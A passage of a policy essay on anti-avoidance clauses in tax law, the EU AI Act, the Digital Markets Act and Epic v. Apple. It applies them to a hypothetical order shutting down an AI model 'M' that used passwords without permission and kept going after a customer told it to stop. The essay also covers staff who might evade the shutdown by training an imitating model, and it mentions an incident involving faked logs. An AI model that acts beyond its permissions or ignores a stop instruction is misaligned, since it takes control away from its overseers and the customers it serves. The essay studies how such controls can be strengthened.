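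It's not clear that this has happened in Britain. Parliament had required the disclosure of avoidance schemes since 2004, and it kept adding measures after 2013. Chambers' *International Tax 2026* (2026) describes penalties for advisers who enable abusive schemes and for taxpayers who repeatedly use schemes that HMRC has defeated. Weisbach could reply that the British clause is too narrow to have the effect he had in mind. In any case, his argument holds only if people expect to lose when they try an odd transaction.

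### When a clause makes a loophole unprofitable

A person who cares only about the outcome will choose a narrow reading when

benefit > chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction

If a rule's wording permits the conduct, there is no chance of a sanction, so reading the rule narrowly is always advantageous. An anti-avoidance clause creates some chance of a sanction, but it may not be enough to deter the conduct.

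We can return to the account manager and the small model, with the same invented figures of a $5,000 benefit and a $20,000 sanction. We can also assume a 70% chance that the company would decide the clause applied if somebody found out.

| Order | Chance that someone finds out | Chance of a sanction | Expected cost | Does using the small model pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 50% | 0% | $0 | Yes |
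| Clause, few checks | 20% | 14% | $2,800 | Yes |
| Clause, many checks | 50% | 35% | $7,000 | No |

The clause deters him once the chance of discovery exceeds about 36%. The head of safety could also deter him by increasing the sanction, though a harsh sanction under a clause with unclear limits would frighten people who have done nothing wrong.

The size of the penalty matters a lot to taxpayers, because without one, those who lose only have to pay the tax they would have owed anyway. Suppose a scheme saves £100,000. Without a penalty, a taxpayer who loses is no worse off than if they had never tried, apart from fees and interest. Loomer described the resulting attitude as "Oh, let's try it." With Britain's 60% penalty, the taxpayer gains £100,000 by winning and loses £60,000 by losing, so the scheme is profitable on average if the chance of losing is below 62.5%. With Canada's 25% penalty,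 the threshold is 80%.

Adding an anti-avoidance clause to a statute may not deter an AI company if the penalty is too small. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If a company expected to earn an extra $50 million by launching a month early, the fine for one violation alone wouldn't deter it, even if the fine were certain. A lawsuit could still cost the company more than the fine, through bad publicity or a court order.

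These sums assume that people calculate. Many players in the moral wiggle room experiments seemed to want an excuse more than the money. An anti-avoidance clause takes away the excuse that "the order didn't mention it", so it might influence such people even if nobody checks. This seems plausible, but those experiments didn't test it.

### How the clauses have performed

The British panel published its first opinion in 2017. Drysdale reports that in its first twelve cases, every member who sat agreed that the scheme was unreasonable. By June 2022 it had published 19 opinions, at least 80% of them about contrived ways of paying employees or directors, according to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022). By then HMRC had issued over 3,700 notices applying the opinions to taxpayers.

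The taxpayer doesn't always lose. In HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 26 April 2022* (2022), the panel found it reasonable for someone to repay a loan from their company through transactions between companies in the same group. The panel has sided with HMRC in more recent cases, including one on avoiding inheritance tax by giving shares to an employee trust (HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026*, 2026).

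This record shows that the clause works against crude schemes but little about subtler ones, because the panel sees only the cases HMRC refers, and HMRC has little reason to refer a case it expects to lose. The record also can't show how many schemes people abandoned because of the clause, which matters most for deterrence.

To measure deterrence, researchers compare how much tax companies pay before and after a country adopts a clause. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, compared companies in countries that introduced or strengthened a clause with companies in countries that hadn't. Avoidance fell significantly after the change. It fell most among companies that had previously avoided the most tax, and in countries where the taxpayer has to prove that a transaction is acceptable.

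Cowx and Kerr circulated an early version of the study in 2020, which used a simpler method and gives a rough size for the effect. Companies' reported tax rates rose by at least two percentage points, or about £200,000 a year for a company with £10 million in profits. Companies that had avoided less tax than their peers showed no clear change.

It is hard to know how much of this the clauses caused, because governments that adopt one are often cracking down in other ways too, by hiring auditors or demanding more disclosure. In the early version, Cowx and Kerr controlled for several other anti-avoidance rules and still found an effect, but they couldn't control for everything a tax authority might do. In *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019) found that avoidance fell among 517 Chinese companies after China's clause took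 effect on January 1, 2008. But China cut its main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25% on the same day, which gave many companies less to gain from avoidance.

The result about the burden of proof is some evidence that the clauses themselves reduce avoidance. If avoidance fell only because of a general crackdown, it's not obvious why the drop would depend on who has to prove what in court. But countries that put the burden on taxpayers may also be tougher in other ways. If the result is right, Britain gave up some deterrence by putting the burden on HMRC, in exchange for more protection for people who had done nothing abusive.

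Tax authorities also receive a return from every company every year. An anti-avoidance clause in an order about an AI system might deter staff much less if the head of safety finds out only by chance what they did.

### Clauses in AI and technology law

The EU AI Act has a targeted clause about classification. Systems used in certain areas, such as hiring, normally count as high-risk, but a provider can decide that its own system is exempt, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk duties could describe almost any product that way.

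Under Article 80, as the EU adopted it in 2024, a national authority that doubts a provider's classification of its system can evaluate the system. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the authority orders the provider to comply, regardless of the provider's intent. A provider that made an honest mistake faces a fine only if it doesn't comply in time. But if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements, the provider can be fined even if it complies promptly.

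Nobody can yet judge how well this works, because providers of these systems have no high-risk duties to avoid until December 2027. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Detailed guidelines would make it harder for a provider to pass off a deliberate misclassification as a mistake, but they would also show providers how to describe a system to keep it out of the high-risk category.

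The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates "gatekeepers" such as Apple and Meta, has a broader clause. Article 13 forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below the size thresholds. It also forbids gatekeepers from undermining effective compliance with their main duties, including through contracts, technical design or screen layout. This second part has no purpose test, so a gatekeeper can breach it without meaning to.

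One of the main duties requires Apple to let people install apps from outside its own store. Apple allowed this in 2024 but introduced new terms for developers, including a fee of 50 cents for each first annual installation above a million. In March 2024 the Commission said that these terms "may be defeating the purpose" of the duty, in effect accusing Apple of creative compliance. But in its preliminary findings in April 2025, the Commission treated the terms as a breach of the main duty itself. The fines it imposed on Apple and Meta that month, in other cases, were also for breaches of main duties. A regulator that can read the main duty broadly may not need the anti-avoidance clause very often.

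The part about splitting services would be useful in AI law, for example against a developer that used distillation to get below SB 53's compute threshold. Legislators could prohibit developers from dividing or restructuring their training to stay below the threshold. A developer that trained a small model because it is cheaper to run would still comply if it could show that this was its real reason.

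SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had a clause to stop developers from using corporate structure to escape liability, for example by putting their riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money to pay damages. A court would have had to ignore the separation and hold the affiliated companies jointly liable if they had "purposely and unreasonably" limited their liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. The word "unreasonably" mattered because companies routinely set up subsidiaries to limit their liability, and the law generally allows it. The clause covered only who would be liable, so it added nothing to the bill's shutdown duty.

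### Vagueness, overcaution and selective use

Critics object that people can't tell in advance what a general clause forbids. The first British guidance ran to 171 pages, with 41 worked examples, according to Tax Journal's *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (2013). A taxpayer whose plan wasn't among the examples still had to guess. International Tax Review's *Insights on the latest UK GAAR Guidance* notes that the rule is aimed at abusive schemes, but its threshold tests could also describe everyday planning.

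The double reasonableness test answers much of this objection, because someone in a gray area should win. The uncertainty also falls mainly on people trying to get around the rules. An engineer who simply stops every machine on the list doesn't have to wonder what the clause means. This is an advantage over the principle about "unnecessary risk", which all staff would have to interpret before doing anything. But this advantage depends on somebody judging the engineer's motives fairly, and some would defend her right to rely on the rules' wording even if her motives were bad.

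The concern that these clauses make people overcautious is harder to dismiss. Cowx and Kerr's later paper, *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, examined 12 cases in which a country introduced or changed a general anti-avoidance clause. Over the next two years, growth in foreign investment into those countries was 9.7 to 11.6 percentage points lower than in countries that hadn't made the change. The paper reached similar conclusions after excluding investment that only passes through a country on paper. Some of the lost investment may have made sense only because of the tax avoidance, in which case the clause worked as intended, but some of it was probably ordinary business that investors took elsewhere.

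An engineer at an AI company can't take her work to another country, but she can refuse to do anything the order doesn't expressly allow. That refusal is often what the head of safety wants when the order is to shut something down. But it would be dangerous if the list of exceptions left out the hospital pharmacy and she switched off its prescription checks to protect herself.

A clause can also give officials too much choice about whom to pursue. The American law against splitting deposits was meant to help catch criminals such as drug traffickers and money launderers. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined a sample of cases in which tax investigators had seized money under that law, and found that about nine in ten involved money from legal sources. Many of the owners were small businesses. Investigators could spot a run of $9,000 deposits more easily than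 they could prove another crime.

HMRC chooses its targets too, and Tax Adviser complains that it keeps sending the panel near-identical employment schemes with predictable outcomes. Other taxpayers learn little from these cases about where the limits are. But this use of the clause is fairly consistent, since people who bought the same scheme get the same answer. In a company, the greater danger is that a manager will use the clause against someone they dislike and overlook the same conduct in a friend. This is harder to do when the manager must put the case to people outside the team, as HMRC must to the panel.

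### The order about M, with a clause

The head of safety could keep the detailed order, with its list of machines and its exception for the hospital, and add this:

> I am stopping M because it has used passwords without permission and carried on after a customer told it to stop. I will treat you as having left M running if you move M's work to another system, or copy, rename, license or imitate M, or get someone else to do any of these things, and all of the following are true: (1) work that this order was meant to stop carries on, using a system that may have the same fault; (2) a fair-minded person who knew the facts would conclude that getting around this order was one of your main reasons; and (3) nobody who had read this message could reasonably think I would accept what you did. If you have already done something that meets this description, undo it now without waiting for me to ask.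 This rule does not apply to anything I have agreed to in writing.

The clause would cover the researcher if she trained the small model on Friday night so that the customer's job could resume, and it would cover the account manager who asked her to. It wouldn't cover the many other models that were trained on some of M's writing from the web, because nobody built them to get around the order. That removes the need to define a model trained "mainly" on M's output. The clause also wouldn't cover the account manager if he gave the job to an unrelated model from another company, because he would be avoiding the penalty for lateness without using a system likely to share M's fault.

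The anti-avoidance clause probably wouldn't stop the researcher from training M's successor on the output she had already collected. She planned that work before anyone mentioned a shutdown, and a sensible colleague might think the head of safety wouldn't mind. If the head of safety does mind, they need to mention the data in the detailed part of the order.

The company could fairly discipline an employee who leaves a listed machine running, without examining their motives, unless they had made an honest mistake or couldn't reach the machine in time. But to discipline someone under the clause, the company should have to prove all three conditions, based on what the employee knew on Friday and not what investigators learned later. If the account manager told the researcher that the head of safety had approved the small model, and the researcher had no reason to doubt him, only he should be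 disciplined.

It would be unfair to discipline someone for a choice a reasonable colleague would defend, or for a practice the company had tolerated. If staff had moved jobs to the research cluster during the last two shutdowns and the head of safety had known and said nothing, the third condition would be hard to meet.

The company can still undo an arrangement without punishing anyone. Under Article 80, an authority can correct a provider's classification without showing that the provider meant to cheat. The head of safety can likewise switch off the small model on Saturday morning, before finding out why the researcher built it.

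The account manager may claim that he only wanted to see how well a small model could imitate M. He would then have to explain why the experiment needed his customer's passwords and had to be finished by Monday.

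## Who decides what an order meant

Whether the account manager's explanation works depends on who hears it. The head of safety wrote the order and is angry about the weekend, so they will probably call the small model a dodge. The account manager's own boss is responsible for the same customer and may well read the same clause and call it an experiment.

When they read the order and what they know also matter. On Friday afternoon, a "no" from the head of safety would have made the customer's report late. By Monday the job is finished, and a "no" means disciplining a colleague. And unless someone finds the message in which the account manager asked the researcher for a replacement for M, the head of safety has only the account manager's word about why he wanted the model.

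In several real disputes, too, a different reader, an earlier review or fuller records might have changed the decision about what a rule required, even with the same wording. OpenAI decided for itself what its safeguards rule required for GPT-5.3-Codex. EcoHealth's funder challenged EcoHealth's reading of the stop condition years after the mouse experiment. Before anyone had published the evidence of faked logs, California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported.

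### How US courts read their own orders

Judges face this problem when someone gets around an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A party that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge who wrote the order often decides whether the party disobeyed it.

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits what a judge can later claim to have meant by an injunction. The injunction must "state its terms specifically" and describe "in reasonable detail" what it forbids or requires, without referring to another document.

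In *Stetson v. Stetson* (1942), a dispute between two hat companies, a federal appeals court held that a judge could treat "a violation of the spirit of the injunction" as a breach even if nobody had disregarded its strict letter. Judge Smith of another appeals court relied on that passage in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2025) to uphold a contempt finding against Apple.

Smith also relied on *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949), in which an employer under a court order had adopted a scheme that the order didn't mention. The Supreme Court reasoned that if this omission excused the employer, the judge would have to issue a new order against that scheme, the employer would invent another, and so on. It added that a party who takes a calculated risk can't complain about bearing the burden of any uncertainty in the order.

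But in 1924 the Supreme Court also held that judges may not expand an order "beyond the meaning of its terms", though they should read those terms in light of the lawsuit's purpose. Courts have cited both principles ever since. According to Apple's account of the case law in Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order*, some courts look only at the "four corners" of the order and require a violation of its clear text. Epic denies that the courts are divided. A Chicago appeals court gave that view some support in 1995, when it warned that injunctions would "spring loopholes" under "narrow literalism".

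### Epic v. Apple

Apple takes a commission of up to 30% when iPhone users buy digital goods inside an app. In 2020 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued over Apple's rules, including a ban on telling users about other ways to pay. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that this ban violated California law. Her 2021 injunction was 75 words long, according to the Federalist Society. It barred Apple from "prohibiting developers" from including buttons, links or "other calls to action" that direct customers to other ways to pay, but it didn't mention commissions.

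While it appealed, Apple considered two ways to comply. It could charge nothing on purchases made through links but tightly restrict how the links looked, or it could lift most restrictions and charge a 27% commission. In January 2024, on the day the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, Apple introduced both the commission and the restrictions.

On a $10 purchase inside an app, a developer paid Apple $3. If the customer bought through a link instead, the developer paid Apple $2.70 plus a fee to whoever processed the payment. Apple knew this fee would be more than the 30 cents saved, so developers would earn less by using links. Apple also required "buttons" to have the same background color as the page, which made them invisible, and showed customers a warning before they left the app. Staff chose the words "external website" for the warning because the phrase sounded scary.

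Epic went back to court two months later. Gonzalez Rogers held nine days of hearings, came to suspect that Apple was hiding how it had made its decisions, and ordered it to produce the documents. In April 2025 she held the company in contempt. She wrote that courts look to an injunction's spirit when a party adopts a "dubiously literal interpretation" of it, particularly to evade its goals. She banned Apple from charging any commission on linked purchases and referred the company and one of its officers for criminal investigation.

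In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding. Smith wrote for the court that the invisible buttons and a rule limiting developers to five templates for their links violated the strict letter of the injunction. The court assumed that the other design restrictions, including the warning, did not violate its letter, but found that they still violated its "implicit command to refrain from action designed to defeat it", a phrase from a 1960 Supreme Court opinion.

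The court's reasoning about the commission is harder to classify. It argued from the text that "prohibit" can mean "severely hinder", and concluded that a 27% commission had that effect. But it wrote in a footnote that the text "does not address commissions at all". Apple (2026) quoted that footnote in its reply brief to the Supreme Court as proof that the judges had to rely on the injunction's spirit to rule against it. Epic Games (2026) told the justices that Gonzalez Rogers had forbidden Apple to prohibit developers from steering users elsewhere, and a prohibitive fee arguably prohibits steering.

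The Ninth Circuit overturned the total ban on commissions. The injunction had forbidden only prohibitive ones, so banning them all looked more like a punishment than a way to make Apple comply.

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a judge may find contempt based on an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction is "silent as to the conduct" (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). It had declined a similar question in 2015. The federal government filed a brief supporting neither side, but it rejected violating "the spirit of the injunction" as the standard (AppleInsider, *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments*, 2026). In November, Epic replied that Apple's standard would create "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). The justices will hear argument on January 11, 2027 (U.S. Supreme Court docket,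 *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026).

### Who should bear the doubt

The best argument for Apple is that it lacked fair notice. In *The Apple-Epic Feud Goes to the Supreme Court*, Lyons (2026) points out that even the Ninth Circuit didn't say at what rate a commission becomes prohibitive, so he thinks it was wrong to punish Apple for failing to predict that rate. If an order doesn't cover some conduct, he argues, the other side should ask the judge to change it, and the judge should be responsible for writing it clearly.

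This would be persuasive if Apple had chosen 12% and guessed wrong. But Apple's own analysis showed that links wouldn't be worth using, so it knew it had crossed the line even without knowing exactly where the line was. Lyons's approach would also let every party evade an order once without penalty before the judge closes the gap. That might be tolerable in a fee dispute, where the judge can sometimes order compensation later, but a single evasion of a shutdown order could last the whole weekend.

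However, his argument is strong when nobody has evidence of intent, and most companies don't leave records of internal discussions about how to make a screen "scarier". The account manager's case could easily look more like the 12% commission.

Even if the Supreme Court adopts the narrow standard, it may not clear Apple completely, because the Ninth Circuit also found that Apple violated the order's literal terms. The Supreme Court's ruling will apply to contempt in federal courts. If California wins an injunction against OpenAI in state court, California's contempt law will apply, though state judges may still find the ruling persuasive.

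Apple also had an opponent with a financial reason to read its new terms closely and the money to go back to court, but M's customers may never learn that anyone ordered a shutdown. The contempt finding came 15 months after Apple's plan, so a company that wants a model off by Friday has to decide, before sending the order, who will interpret it.

### A named interpreter outside the team

The head of safety could name one person to settle what the order means. That person shouldn't belong to a team that gains from keeping M on. Britain's GAAR Advisory Panel does a similar job for tax, though its opinions don't bind the courts. Smith suggested another version for Apple, in which an independent, court-appointed analyst would support a reasonable commission.

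The head of safety knows best what they wanted from a directive, but there should be someone else to appeal to, because people who think someone has tricked them may read their own orders too broadly. Gonzalez Rogers interpreted her own injunction and was right about Apple's conduct, but she then banned commissions that the injunction had allowed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which supported the company's reading of its safeguards rule, was outside the product team but still inside the company.

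There is limited evidence that outside interpreters work, because the tax panel has mostly dealt with crude schemes. Interpreters need time to learn the facts. The panel can study documents for weeks, but an interpreter who gets a call at 17:30 on Friday about a hospital pharmacy might have ten minutes. The interpreter could give a provisional answer for the weekend and reconsider it on Monday. A deputy could be on call in case the interpreter can't be reached.

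### A duty to ask first

A duty to ask requires staff to get an answer before they act on a doubtful reading of an order. Its biggest advantage is that the company doesn't have to prove why someone broke the rule. If the account manager moves his job without asking, investigators only need to establish that he didn't ask.

American telephone companies were in a similar position after a court-approved settlement broke up the Bell monopoly in the 1980s. Judge Harold Greene read the settlement according to its purpose, so the regional Bell companies routinely asked for permission before entering new businesses instead of risking contempt. Lyons argues that this held them back while the industry was changing quickly. Appeals judges sometimes read the settlement more narrowly than Greene had, so the companies may have asked for permission they didn't need. Congress replaced the arrangement in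 1996. Lyons is only one critic, but the harm he describes is plausible for any company that has to wait for an answer before trying something new.

Asking about a shutdown order does less harm if M stays off until somebody answers. The account manager then gains nothing by asking slowly or arguing at length. But too many questions could overwhelm the person answering. If 30 people each send a question at 16:00 on Friday and each question takes ten minutes to answer, the last person gets an answer at 21:00, three hours after the deadline. Asking also has to be easy. In Hoeft and colleagues' version of the moral wiggle room game, a one-cent fee deterred many players from looking up the consequences of their choice.

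The account manager could still say he didn't ask because he had no doubt. The head of safety can prevent this by basing the duty to ask on what a reading would result in, for example by requiring staff to ask about any reading that leaves M running, however confident they feel.

### A written statement of purpose

Writing down the purpose when issuing an order helps whoever has to interpret it later. It also stops the issuer from inventing a new purpose after something goes wrong.

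In the Apple case, Gonzalez Rogers had explained in 2021 that Apple's rules prevented users from making informed choices. The Ninth Circuit relied on this explanation in ruling partly for each side. It ruled against Apple because the company's restrictions kept customers from learning about other ways to pay. It also ruled against the ban on all commissions, because charging a commission doesn't by itself hide anything from customers. And it let Apple stop developers from making their own links more prominent than Apple's payment option, since that too would undermine informed choice.

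Trade groups supporting Apple argue that a contempt finding based on an injunction's unstated purpose conflicts with Rule 65, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). The Ninth Circuit replied that the rule governs what an injunction must contain and doesn't limit what judges may consult when they interpret the injunction. A judge could avoid much of this dispute by stating the purpose in the injunction.

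A statement of purpose takes a minute or two to write, so it suits urgent orders. But a hurried statement can be too narrow. If the head of safety mentions only stolen passwords and M turns out to have been deleting files too, someone could argue that a copy of M without any passwords is safe to run. There is also little reason to think the statement will change the behavior of someone who disagrees with it, since the account manager knew why M had to stop and moved his job anyway.

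### Disclosure of the reading adopted

The head of safety could instead let staff act on their own reading of an order as long as they immediately say what that reading is. Tax authorities do something similar. In Britain, promoters of certain avoidance schemes must report them to HMRC, which gives each scheme a number that its users put on their tax returns. In the United States, large corporations list on their returns the uncertain tax positions for which they have set money aside in case they lose. Officials can then challenge a reading or ask for a change in the law before others adopt the same reading.

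Apple's case shows how much can be missing from a disclosure. The company sent the court a Notice of Compliance summarizing its new terms, and later called the notice transparent. Epic could see the 27% commission, which was enough to start the dispute. But Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had tried to mislead the court with pretextual reasons. For instance, Apple said it had based the commission on a consultants' report dated January 2024, but it seems to have chosen the rate in July 2023.

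OpenAI's note about its "ambiguous" safeguards rule was more candid, but it came out with the model, so critics could only complain.

Disclosure's main advantage in an emergency is that it doesn't delay anyone. It works well when the issuer can easily reverse what somebody has done, but badly if the harm happens before anyone reads the message. That might happen if the account manager announces at 17:59 on Friday that a research cluster doesn't count as production, and the head of safety sees this on Monday.

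The order about M already states its purpose, so the head of safety could add the other three devices in a few lines:

> If your reading of this order would leave M, or a model that imitates it, running anywhere after 18:00 on Friday, ask me before you act on that reading. If I don't answer within 15 minutes, ask the head of security. You may also appeal my answers to them, and their decision stands until Monday. Turn the system off while you wait for an answer, unless that could injure someone. If it could, keep the system on only to prevent the injury, and tell us both immediately what you did and why.

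The engineer could leave the hospital pharmacy's copy on without permission, but would have to tell someone. The account manager would have to ask about the research cluster, and failing to ask would itself be a breach.

### Who interprets a framework under SB 53

Under California's law, a large developer writes its own safety framework and is the first to interpret it, deciding what it requires each time the developer launches a model. If the developer doesn't comply, only the attorney general can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million depending on the severity of the violation. A judge would then have the final say, but if the attorney general never sues, the developer's interpretation stands.

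To challenge it, the attorney general needs to know what happened inside the company, and whistleblowers are one source of that information. SB 53 protects covered employees from retaliation. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

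These protections are weaker for someone who objects to a convenient reading. An employee who reports a violation of the law needs reasonable cause to believe that one occurred, which is harder to be confident of when the company's lawyers can defend its interpretation. The statute also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees may safely report. This fall OpenAI fired three safety employees over alleged sharing of confidential information with independent evaluators, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They dispute the company's account, according to the Associated Press.

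The attorney general can also demand documents. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bonta sued in November. A subpoena might reveal why a company chose a reading, as documents did in Apple's case, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

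In their November report for Carnegie, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53's approach "trust but verify" and want California to strengthen the verification. They recommend building the state's capacity to evaluate models and ensuring the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also say the early choice of how detailed frameworks should be will have lasting effects. More detail would leave a developer less to interpret at launch, but it would also create new loopholes.

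Independent experts may be hard to keep. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer has moved to the state Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves show that companies and the state are recruiting from the same small group, though they don't suggest that the experts' advice was biased.

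### The case for leaving interpretation with developers

Developers know their systems best. An official who has never run a test for long-range autonomy may struggle to judge whether a substitute test is good enough, and testing methods change too quickly for the state to specify them all. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies. Letting developers try different approaches, while requiring them to disclose the evidence, gives legislators a better basis for writing laws.

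Strict interpretation by outsiders could also lead companies to promise less. If a judge might read ambitious sentences in the way least convenient for the company, its lawyers will delete them before it publishes the framework.

But knowing how a model works doesn't help a developer know what the public took its promise to mean. OpenAI's engineers knew the most about GPT-5.3-Codex, and yet anyone who read the framework could see that the safeguards column didn't mention autonomy. Developers could keep making the technical judgments while having less freedom to interpret the wording. In contract disputes, courts often resolve real ambiguity against the party that drafted the text, and California could treat safety frameworks the same way. Developers might then promise less, but people would know what they had promised.

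The federal government has so far left even more to developers. Duball reports that OpenAI and other companies agreed to a nonbinding White House framework that includes commitments to stronger internal oversight and independent audits. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had circulated an early version. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said afterwards that the developers would have to make the commitments more specific, so the companies will help decide what they agreed to.

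Developers can fairly say that outside review is too slow when they have to stop a dangerous model within the hour. That argument is much weaker for a launch, because developers choose the date and can publish how they interpret an unclear rule a couple of weeks earlier.
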